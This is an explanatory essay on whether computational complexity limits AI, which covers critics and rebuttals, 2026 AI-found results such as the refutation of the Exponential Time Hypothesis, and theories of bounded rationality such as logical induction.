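Several people have made parts of this argument. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, argued in two 2014 blog posts that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His example was computational chemistry, which is still hard although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. Toby Walsh wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements in AI are "no match for computational complexity". Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, wrote in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, published in Scientific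 American, that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not fear a lack of work.

None of the three concluded that AI would stay near the human level. Naam's best-known calculation starts with an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that it would then improve at a runaway pace. Myhrvold was writing about jobs. He now thinks AI will match human intelligence after "three to five miracles", Boyle (2025) reports in *Prediction human level AI is just a few miracles away*.

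### Hard problems with easy cases

The travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. A list of 85,900 cities has about 10³⁸⁶⁵⁰⁰ possible routes, but Gwern notes that researchers have solved a case of that size exactly. A program doesn't have to try every route, because it can discard a whole group at once if it can show that every route in the group is longer than one it has already found.

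Planning programs have had similar success. Gwern cites a program by Jussi Rintanen that turned an airport planning problem into a puzzle with 1.46 million switches and 141.5 million rules, and found a plan of 85 steps. The examiner's puzzle in the last section had only 100 switches and 400 rules.

The same kind of program fails on some small cases. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes without two of them sharing. Aaronson points out that the satisfiability programs of 2011, given this problem as a list of rules, would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. Theorists have proved that large classes of methods must fail in this way. The difficulty lies in the method, since counting the pigeons settles the question. A more intelligent machine might therefore gain more by noticing such patterns than by searching faster.

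### Good enough answers

Often nobody needs the best answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, that would add less than five kilometres.

Chess programs don't need perfect answers either, even though chess on ever larger boards is EXPTIME-complete. Gwern gives ratings from 2016 of 3358 for the program Komodo and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The standard formula turns that difference into an expected score for Komodo of

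1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

so Komodo should take about 94 per cent of the points, if ratings for people and programs are comparable. This is also Gwern's answer to Myhrvold, who gave chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI. Both games are hard in the same technical sense as the problems he expected to stay out of reach.

A planner can sometimes change the task instead. Gwern mentions warehouse robots that navigate worse than people but manage well once someone has put barcodes on the floor.

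The limits that complexity theory describes also apply to people. When theorists call a problem intractable, Aaronson says, they generally mean that it is at least as hard for humans as for computers. In *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) adds that robots wouldn't need to solve NP-complete problems quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need to be smarter than us, with heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) that are imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave us.

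A limit that applies to both people and computers doesn't show how far apart their abilities are. Suppose a person can try every setting of ten switches, and a computer can check a quadrillion times as many settings. Each extra switch doubles the work, so the computer can handle only about 50 more switches. Still, 60 switches is more than "slightly larger" than ten. If the work grew with the square of the problem's size instead, the same computer could solve a problem about 30 million times larger than the person could.

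### Naam's calculation

Naam applied the argument to AI research. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and makers at level 1 build an AI at level 2. The AI can do twice as much design work as its makers, which is enough for a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent. Naam multiplied this factor by the makers' level, which puts the successor at 1.41, only about 70 per cent of the AI's own level. He concluded that this was "not escape velocity".

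The calculation conflicts with its own starting point. The makers have just designed a mind at level 2, so twice as much work should produce one at 2 × 1.41, or 2.83. Gwern's simpler objection is that an AI could get a successor as intelligent as itself by making a copy.

Naam's second post used a better model, in which a mind at level 1 can design one at level 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had graphed several versions, and whenever difficulty grew faster than intelligence, the improvements died away. The table uses one simple version. Designing a mind at level x takes x² units of research. The makers can do four units in a generation, a level-2 AI can do eight, and so on.

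| Mind | Same computing, each design from scratch | Same computing, building on earlier research | Computing doubles each generation, each design from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| Tenth | 4.0 | 17.8 | 1,024 |

The levels approach a ceiling of 4 only if no generation gets more computing power or uses its predecessors' research. Naam acknowledged that the graph left out new hardware acquired over time. Gwern thinks assuming fixed computing power makes sense only for something like an AI permanently confined to one machine. But it is also an assumption that computing power will grow, and as the last section explained, it can't double forever.

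Progress can also speed up on fixed hardware. Tom Davidson, quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen*, finds a threshold in how much improvement each round of software research yields. Above it, each doubling of the software's efficiency comes faster than the last, at least for a while, and below it, each takes longer. The square law is below the threshold, but nobody has shown that AI research follows it. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly reply to Naam, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilizations from probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

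Even a ceiling of 4 would not keep AI near the human level, since a system at that ceiling would be four times as good at AI research as the whole team that started the process. Walsh's own argument from diminishing returns has a similar gap. He points out that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system may never get beyond doubling its intelligence. But the limit depends on where the improvements start and how large the first one is.

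It is also unclear what doubling intelligence would mean. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale, so a score like 4 doesn't tell us what the machine could do. Gwern notes that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and are probably not 113 times as intelligent by any sensible measure, but can do things cats can't, such as travel to the Moon.

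### Small advantages

A small advantage can bring a large reward. Suppose a delivery company spends £97 for every £100 it earns. If better route planning cuts its costs by 1 per cent, its profit rises by about a third, from £3 to £3.97.

Advantages can also build up. If Komodo has a 94 per cent chance of beating Carlsen in each game, ignoring draws, it wins a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. A plan with 50 steps that must all go right succeeds 8 per cent of the time if each step works 95 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent if each works 99 per cent of the time.

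A planner gets this benefit only if it has many chances to use its advantage and rivals can't copy that advantage quickly. In tasks where even the best possible method would do little better than existing ones, such as forecasting next month's daily weather, a planner may have little advantage to build on. The premise that small advantages don't matter is therefore false in general, but someone who expects an AI to win a particular contest still has to show that small advantages matter there.

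Software has another advantage that doesn't depend on solving larger problems. Gwern notes that a Go champion needs about fifteen years of training, while anyone who has a champion-level program can copy it to another computer.

### Where the critics are strongest

Settling for a good answer doesn't always make a problem easier. In the earlier example, each of the 400 rules offers three alternatives. If we set the switches by tossing coins, each rule has a one-in-eight chance of failing, because all three of its alternatives must fail, so we obey 350 rules on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee to obey noticeably more than seven-eighths of the rules on every list of this kind, even when some setting obeys them all. Results like this go back to the PCP theorem, which Aaronson cites against the idea that we can always approximate.

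The world tour was easier to approximate because real distances follow the rules of geometry, so a detour through a third city never shortens a trip. Air fares don't follow that rule. If fares can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a round trip within a thousand times the cheapest, again unless P equals NP. So Walsh has a point when he says that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, even approximately.

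Cryptographers need problems that are hard in almost every case, because they choose keys at random. They believe they have found some, but this is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer testing 10¹⁸ a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. With a good cipher, a nearly correct key is useless, because a single wrong bit turns the message into gibberish. Aaronson describes the whole field of cryptography as an effort to make it false that we can almost always find good enough solutions.

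The worst case may also be the usual one when an intelligent opponent chooses the input. Quicksort, a popular way of sorting a list, typically takes about 20 million comparisons for a million items, but some orderings make it take hundreds of billions. Someone who knows those orderings can send them to a company's server to bring it to a halt.

Aaronson adds that our experience makes heuristics look better than they are, because we don't attempt searches that look hopeless. For example, nobody searches all possible programs for a ten-megabyte one that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson also remarks that asking for the best possible solution often leads to the hard cases.

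These limits are real and could defeat any plan that depends on breaking a sound cipher. But a spy can often read a message by stealing the key from the people or machines that hold it. Gwern lists some of the US National Security Agency's methods, which include intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, tapping cables and exploiting software faults. In a discussion of the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, its writer expected some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence but doubted that this would limit it much in practice.

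### Is human thinking too hard to learn?

A different argument concerns the difficulty of building the AI. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with speculating that an efficient program for holding a human conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved something close to this.

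The argument concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has perfect data about human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program, within a given length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance would. If humans might do any of 10 things in a situation, out of 1,000 possible actions, choosing at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat this by an amount that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex. If situations take n bits to describe, an advantage of 1/n² is enough, so with 100 bits a success rate of 1.01 per cent would do. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly either.

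The proof translates a known hard problem into Ingenia's. Suppose someone gives us a source of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit to be guessed, and promises that either some short, fast program always guesses the bit correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which is true is NP-hard. A fast learner would make it easy, because we could give it the examples several times, test the programs it produces on new examples, and see whether any clearly beats a coin toss. So such a learner can't exist if fast randomized methods can't solve NP-complete problems.

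van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that looks human only in careless tests. In an interview, van Rooij gave the example of someone recalling in conversation a fact they learned half a lifetime ago. ScienceBlog quotes Guest as saying that "there will never be enough computing power" for machine learning to match this.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof requires a learner that works on every source of examples that a fast program could generate. Ingenia's learner only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs are nothing like random dots. A learner could do well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples, so the contradiction does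 not arise.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also prove that tasks computers can already do are intractable. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would apply if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012, or even with the task of telling bright images from dark ones.

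Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles a message. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the person's working, the algorithm may be easy to learn. Without the working, the algorithm could be unlearnable, but then the problem is no longer a natural one. He adds that learning methods have built-in biases that suit some kinds of data. The biases of the 2012 networks, for example, suited photographs. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human-like AI infeasible, and doesn't claim to have proved it feasible.

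Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim about people, though not against the theorem about arbitrary data. AI progress since 2024 can't refute that theorem, because it concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex, and no finite list of successes can settle that. Progress does count against the conclusion that AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard. A program that guessed at random from 50,000 words would almost never get the next word in a human text right, whereas language models often do. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their claim covers every situation a person might face, and that stricter tests would expose the failures.

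Much of the recent progress in AI doesn't bear on the claim that machines can't learn to behave like people. A program can become far better than people at a task without doing it the way they do. The chess engine Komodo, for example, is stronger than Magnus Carlsen but doesn't play like him. Even a sound proof of the claim would therefore leave open how far machines could surpass people.

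## Limits that rested on conjectures, and what AI proofs did to them in 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem assumes that fast randomized algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems. Nobody has proved this, and most claims that a problem is intractable depend on a similar unproved assumption. A proof would have to cover every possible algorithm. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected one published attempt because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

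Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* how far theorists are from such proofs. Any program can be turned into a circuit of simple logic gates that is not much larger than the program's running time, so a problem that needs huge circuits also takes a long time to solve. But for problems in NP, nobody has proved that the number of gates must grow faster than the length of the input. No proof rules out, for example, that a few million gates could solve every satisfiability puzzle that is a million bits long.

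Theorists can prove much more about weaker machines, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers. Suppose such a circuit must determine whether a crowd of n people includes k who all know one another. If it checks every group of k people, the number of gates it needs grows like n to a power proportional to k. Chukhin proved that, for a wide range of k, any circuit with a fixed number of layers needs a number of gates that grows this way. The result doesn't rest on a conjecture, but it doesn't apply to ordinary computers.

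### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, we still don't know how slow the best method for an NP-complete problem must be. To get a sharper answer, theorists studied 3-SAT, the puzzle with switches and three-way rules. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ settings of n switches. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is about 10²¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. But 1.618ⁿ is about 2^(0.69n), so the exponent is still proportional to n.

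In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the hardest puzzles with n switches.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models on 26 October 2026, and AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own the same day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Both companies also produced versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

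Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. (OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound.) If we divide the exponent by n, the result eventually falls below any c, which is what refutes ETH. But it falls very slowly. The table takes C as 1 and uses logarithms to base 2. On the same scale, exhaustive search scores 1 and the 1985 method 0.69.

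| Number of switches | Exponent divided by n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 1.05 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2^1,000 | 0.32 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

### Counting without listing

The new algorithms count all the solutions instead of looking for one, because a count is a sum they can rearrange. Suppose 20 switches fall into two groups of ten, and no rule involves switches from both groups. The 20 switches have about a million settings, but each group has only 1,024. We can count the settings of each group that satisfy its rules, then multiply the two counts.

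In a hard puzzle the rules connect everything, so the groups don't separate. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's algorithm deals with this. Roughly, it spreads the puzzle over many tables. Every two tables share a string of bits, which must match in both. Testing every possible string would be slow, so the algorithm replaces these tests with an exact sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. It can add up each term in whatever order is fastest. It then merges the tables into groups and repeats the process on the groups.

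Each extra level squares the number of tables and divides the exponent by √2. Squaring the number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of that logarithm, which gives the √log n. The log log n comes from an earlier step that breaks a long list of rules into many shorter lists.

### Which limits lost their support

Theorists had used ETH to derive hundreds of other limits. One was that no method could find k people who all know one another in a group of n much faster than the obvious method, which takes about n^k steps. A stronger version of ETH, now also known to be false, implied a similar limit on comparing long lists of data. Fortnow points out that these limits may still hold, and Chukhin notes that the new algorithms aren't known to violate either of them.

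Some of these limits fell. In the Cluster Editing problem, we want to divide people into groups so that everyone knows everyone in their own group and no one outside it, by changing whether two people know each other for at most k pairs. For more than a decade, the fastest known method took about 1.62^k steps, and the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implied that the exponent could not grow more slowly than k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) presents a method whose exponent does grow more slowly than k.

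Other problems gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many switches. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected network. With n sites, the natural translation needs about n log n switches, so the new running time has an exponent of about n × √log n × log log n, which grows faster than n. The travelling-salesman problem has the same difficulty, and Fortnow reports that its best algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

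All NP-hardness results still hold, because the translations that prove them work whether or not ETH is true. The new algorithms don't run in polynomial time, so they leave open whether P equals NP.

Even many of the sharper limits survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that no method solves every satisfiability puzzle of length L in 2^(L^c) steps, for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they divide the exponent by √log n, which shrinks it less than raising it to a fixed power below 1 would.

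For example, a standard translation turns a 3-SAT puzzle of size s into one of size N = s² that can be drawn without crossing lines. ETH implied that the exponent for such puzzles must grow at least as fast as N^0.5. The older conjecture implies only that it can't be as low as N^0.49.

That is a small loss, but the 1990 conjecture rests on the same kind of evidence as ETH did, which is that nobody has found a better algorithm. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) describes theorists as divided over whether an equivalent conjecture is reasonable. Brunner and colleagues have already listed weaker conjectures to fall back on.

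### No faster on any real puzzle

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a puzzle has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every setting. The better of the algorithm's two versions is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables (switches) and clauses (rules), a number with 39,457 digits. Lloyd estimated that the universe can hold 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 2²⁹⁹, so nobody could ever write down a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to help.

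Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin estimated that it beats the best earlier methods on general puzzles only above about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) switches, then lowered this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). Majdoddin also defined a family of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. Counting only the main part of the running time, Majdoddin showed that none of them can help below about 2^6000 switches. Making the algorithm useful would therefore take a different idea rather than refinements to its details.

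A theoretical limit can thus be disproved without any practical gain. Even while people still believed ETH, it implied nothing about puzzles of realistic size. It would have been true even if c were one millionth, and 2^(n/1,000,000) is less than 3 for the airport problem with 1.46 million switches that Rintanen's program solved. Even before October 2026, it was a mistake to cite ETH as proof that a machine could not solve a particular real problem.

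### Other surprises of 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured for decades that solving it takes about n² steps. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and Aaronson (2026) credits an Anthropic model with the crucial idea. For a list of a million numbers, the new method takes about 1 per cent fewer steps.

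The next day OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. They included methods for multiplying large whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey wrote in an October note on the multiplication method that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible. For the Fourier transform, Aaronson says the exponent on log n falls from 1 to 0.9999999999999, which would save less than a hundred-thousandth of one step with a million data points. He doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm, but he has no doubt that some ideas in the release will be useful once people understand them.

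AIAIAI.FYI, citing the mathematician Gil Kalai, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November. Linear programming is the problem of making the best use of limited resources under simple constraints. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization.

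Some proofs showed that a problem was harder than people had hoped. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the power to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4. For grids 10,000 numbers wide, that means about a billion steps, compared with a hundred million if the power were 2, if we ignore constant factors.

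OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of simple equations. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1 per cent. Many limits on approximation used to depend on this conjecture and now depend only on P and NP being different.

### Limits that cannot fall this way

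P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026, when *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) called it the most famous open question in computer science. Anthropic had just proved a result that researchers had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes among that month's results. Separating two classes means proving that one contains problems the other does not, so these proofs establish new limits.

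AI may yet settle P versus NP too. OpenAI's model solved about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company gave it, and Aaronson assumes that P versus NP was among the failures. Genewein and colleagues imagine a time when almost anyone could pay the few dollars needed for a run like the ones that refuted ETH. People would then make far more attempts to prove or refute conjectured limits. If P turned out to equal NP, the NP-complete problems would have polynomial-time methods, but these might also be too slow to use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps for a puzzle with n switches would need 10²⁰⁰ steps for one with 100 switches.

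No discovery of this kind can overturn a theorem, so no program will ever solve the halting problem. The time hierarchy theorem, which establishes that programs can solve more problems when given enough extra time, is equally secure. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result about chess on ever larger boards depends on this theorem, so it will hold however good AI becomes at finding algorithms.

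AI has even lowered one of these limits. The nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take on a blank tape before halting. No program can compute all these numbers, because anyone who had them could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for the nth number of steps and checking whether it had halted. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia proved that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot determine the value of the 8,000th Busy Beaver number. Aaronson reports that by 19 October 2026 a series of AI-assisted improvements had brought that down to the 230th.

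## Reasoning well with limited computing, about the world and oneself

A better algorithm lets a reasoner do more with the same computing, but the reasoner will eventually have to act on unfinished calculations. Theories of perfect rationality don't cover this situation, because they assume every calculation is already complete. Several researchers have tried to define good reasoning for a machine that is always short of time.

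### When to stop thinking

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that a limited reasoner should set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. He called this satisficing. Suppose a house seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, and each week of waiting costs £2,000. The best aspiration level is £280,000. One offer in five reaches it, so on average the seller waits five weeks, accepts £290,000 and keeps £280,000 after costs. A seller who held out for £295,000 would on average wait twenty weeks and keep £257,500.

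This seller must know the range of offers to work out the best aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers have found the best levels for some problems. They add that Simon's work describes many real decision-makers well but gives no general rule for designing one.

In 1971 I. J. Good, who had earlier defined the ultraintelligent machine, suggested a more ambitious standard called "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort spent thinking. An agent with "type I" rationality ignores these and picks the action with the highest expected utility, a measure of how good the results are likely to be. In chess, a type II agent would spend another minute on a move only if the likely improvement were worth more than the minute.

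Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes time. A player who spends twenty seconds estimating whether to think for another minute should first have asked whether the estimate was worth twenty seconds, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. An ideal chess search would look only at the lines of play that reveal the best move, but picking out those lines requires already knowing a lot about the position. I. J. Good proposed a simple, nearly practical procedure for chess, but it was far from optimal.

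### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. They define the best program as

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that machine M can run

E is a class of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in those environments. An agent that runs l*, the program with the highest V, has bounded optimality. V already accounts for time spent thinking, because a chess program that thinks too long loses on time. The program may reason about how to use its time or follow a fixed habit, because V depends only on the results.

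A finite machine always has at least one program that does at least as well as any other it could run. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program has an expected score under tournament rules, and any finite list of scores has a highest one.

That argument doesn't show which program is best. The 10¹²⁰ operations Lloyd estimated for the whole universe would not be enough to test even a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Russell and Subramanian therefore worked out the best program for a much simpler job, sorting mail. A machine scans the address on a letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It can run several address readers, and the slower ones are more accurate.

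Suppose a fast reader takes two seconds and gets 60 per cent of addresses right, while a slow one takes five seconds and gets 90 per cent right. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast reader only | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| Slow reader only | 0.5 × 90% = 45% |
| Fast reader, then slow reader if there is time | 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 57% |

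If the next letter always came after exactly six seconds, the slow reader alone would be best, at 90 per cent. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation with 40 readers, the best sequence needed no extra hardware and did about 7 per cent better than the best single reader when letters came every ten seconds on average.

They also found fast methods for choosing the sequence, but these rely on knowing each reader's speed and accuracy and the pattern of arrivals. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger sets of programs. The regress partly remains, because the designer also has limited time to search for the program and may satisfice by stopping at one that is good enough.

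A looser standard is asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. One program can meet this standard even when nobody knows the deadline in advance. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the deadline turns out to be five seconds, the eight-second program finishes after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. A factor of four is enough for any deadline. But the definition allows any fixed factor, so a program that needed a machine a trillion times faster would also qualify.

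Limited computing can even help players cooperate. If two perfectly rational players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so none in the one before, and so on back to the first. A player with fewer than 100 internal states can't count to the last round, so it can't plan to defect in it. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Neyman's that even for players with many more states, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

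### A market in unproved statements

Bounded optimality sets a standard for what a machine does, but not for what it should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs (logical omniscience). In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays £1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70p means the reasoner is 70 per cent confident. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process publishes more proofs each day.

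Each trader is a program that reads the prices on day n and places its orders, in time that grows at most polynomially with n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses don't. A logical inductor is a computable way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose that each day the market starts trading shares in a new claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. Each share pays £1 if the claim is true, but nobody will calculate the digit for a long time. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. If the price of new claims stayed at 15p, a trader who sold one share in each of 1,000 claims would collect £150 and eventually pay out about £100. By waiting for earlier bets to settle before making new ones, the trader could keep its risk small while its profits grew for ever. If the price stayed at 8p, a trader could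 profit by buying instead. So the price of new claims has to approach 10p. Once a digit is known, the price of its claim moves to £1 or zero. If the digits followed a pattern that a fast program could detect, traders using that program would make money until prices reflected the pattern.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their construction combines many traders into one big trader, adding more traders each day, and then looks for prices at which the big trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices exist because a trader's orders cannot jump when a price changes slightly, just as a pollster can publish a correct forecast if the vote doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly.

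The ban on jumps also lets the market handle paradoxical statements, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50p". At 40p the statement is true, so the share is too cheap, and at 60p it is false, so the share is too expensive. If the market prices a new statement of this kind every day, the prices get so close to 50p that traders, who can respond only gradually to a price, can't profit from whether it is above or below 50p.

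A logical inductor can't solve the halting problem, but it can form sensible beliefs about whether programs halt. Suppose a quick method generates an endless list of programs that never halt, and nobody can prove this of any of them. The probability the inductor assigns to "this program will halt" never falls to zero for any program on the list. But the probability it assigns to "this program will halt within a trillion steps" approaches zero for programs further down the list.

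Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing, doesn't choose which questions to work on, and may take extremely long to reach sensible prices. It also lacks the ability, which one might expect of an ideal reasoner, to approach certainty about a general law as the law is confirmed in case after case, without end. No computable method can do that for every such law and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

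### Choosing as well as believing

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that, unlike a logical inductor, makes decisions. It faces one choice after another, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are fast programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

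Suppose that each day the agent can take either a sum of money, which varies from day to day, or a ticket that pays £1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1. About half of these digits seem to be 1s, so tickets pay about 50p on average. One hypothesis always recommends the money and promises exactly that sum. The agent always receives the sum when it takes the money, so from some day on its estimate can't be lower than the sum on offer. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 49p. This is less than tickets pay on average, so the hypothesis passes its tests, and the agent's estimate can't keep falling below 49p either. Since the agent also has to earn what it estimates, it must learn to take the ticket when the sum is below about 50p and the money when the sum is higher.

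The same rules work for an offer that defeats a logically omniscient agent. One box contains 50p. The other contains £1 if the agent's program would choose the first box, and nothing if it would choose the second. An agent that knew which box it would choose would do better to choose the other, so it could not have known its choice in advance. The bounded agent finds the second box empty whenever it tries it, so it learns to take the 50p.

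Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the immediate reward from each choice, and their theory guarantees good choices only in the long run. They argue that no theory could explain how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for an arbitrary problem. Bounded optimality doesn't conflict with this, because it takes the environment as given and doesn't promise a way to find the best program. Their theory also requires endless testing, which is reasonable for small bets but not for choices that might destroy the agent.

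### Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem

These theories offer beliefs and choices that improve over time, but Rice's theorem limits how certain anyone can be about what programs will do. It applies to any property that depends on what programs do, not on how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing "done" or ever outputting a negative number. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. No checker can therefore approve all harmless programs and only those. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for upgrades. People can still verify many particular programs.

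Löb's theorem concerns a reasoner's trust in its own proofs. For any statement S, if a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) state more loosely that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove that it is sound (that everything it proves is true).

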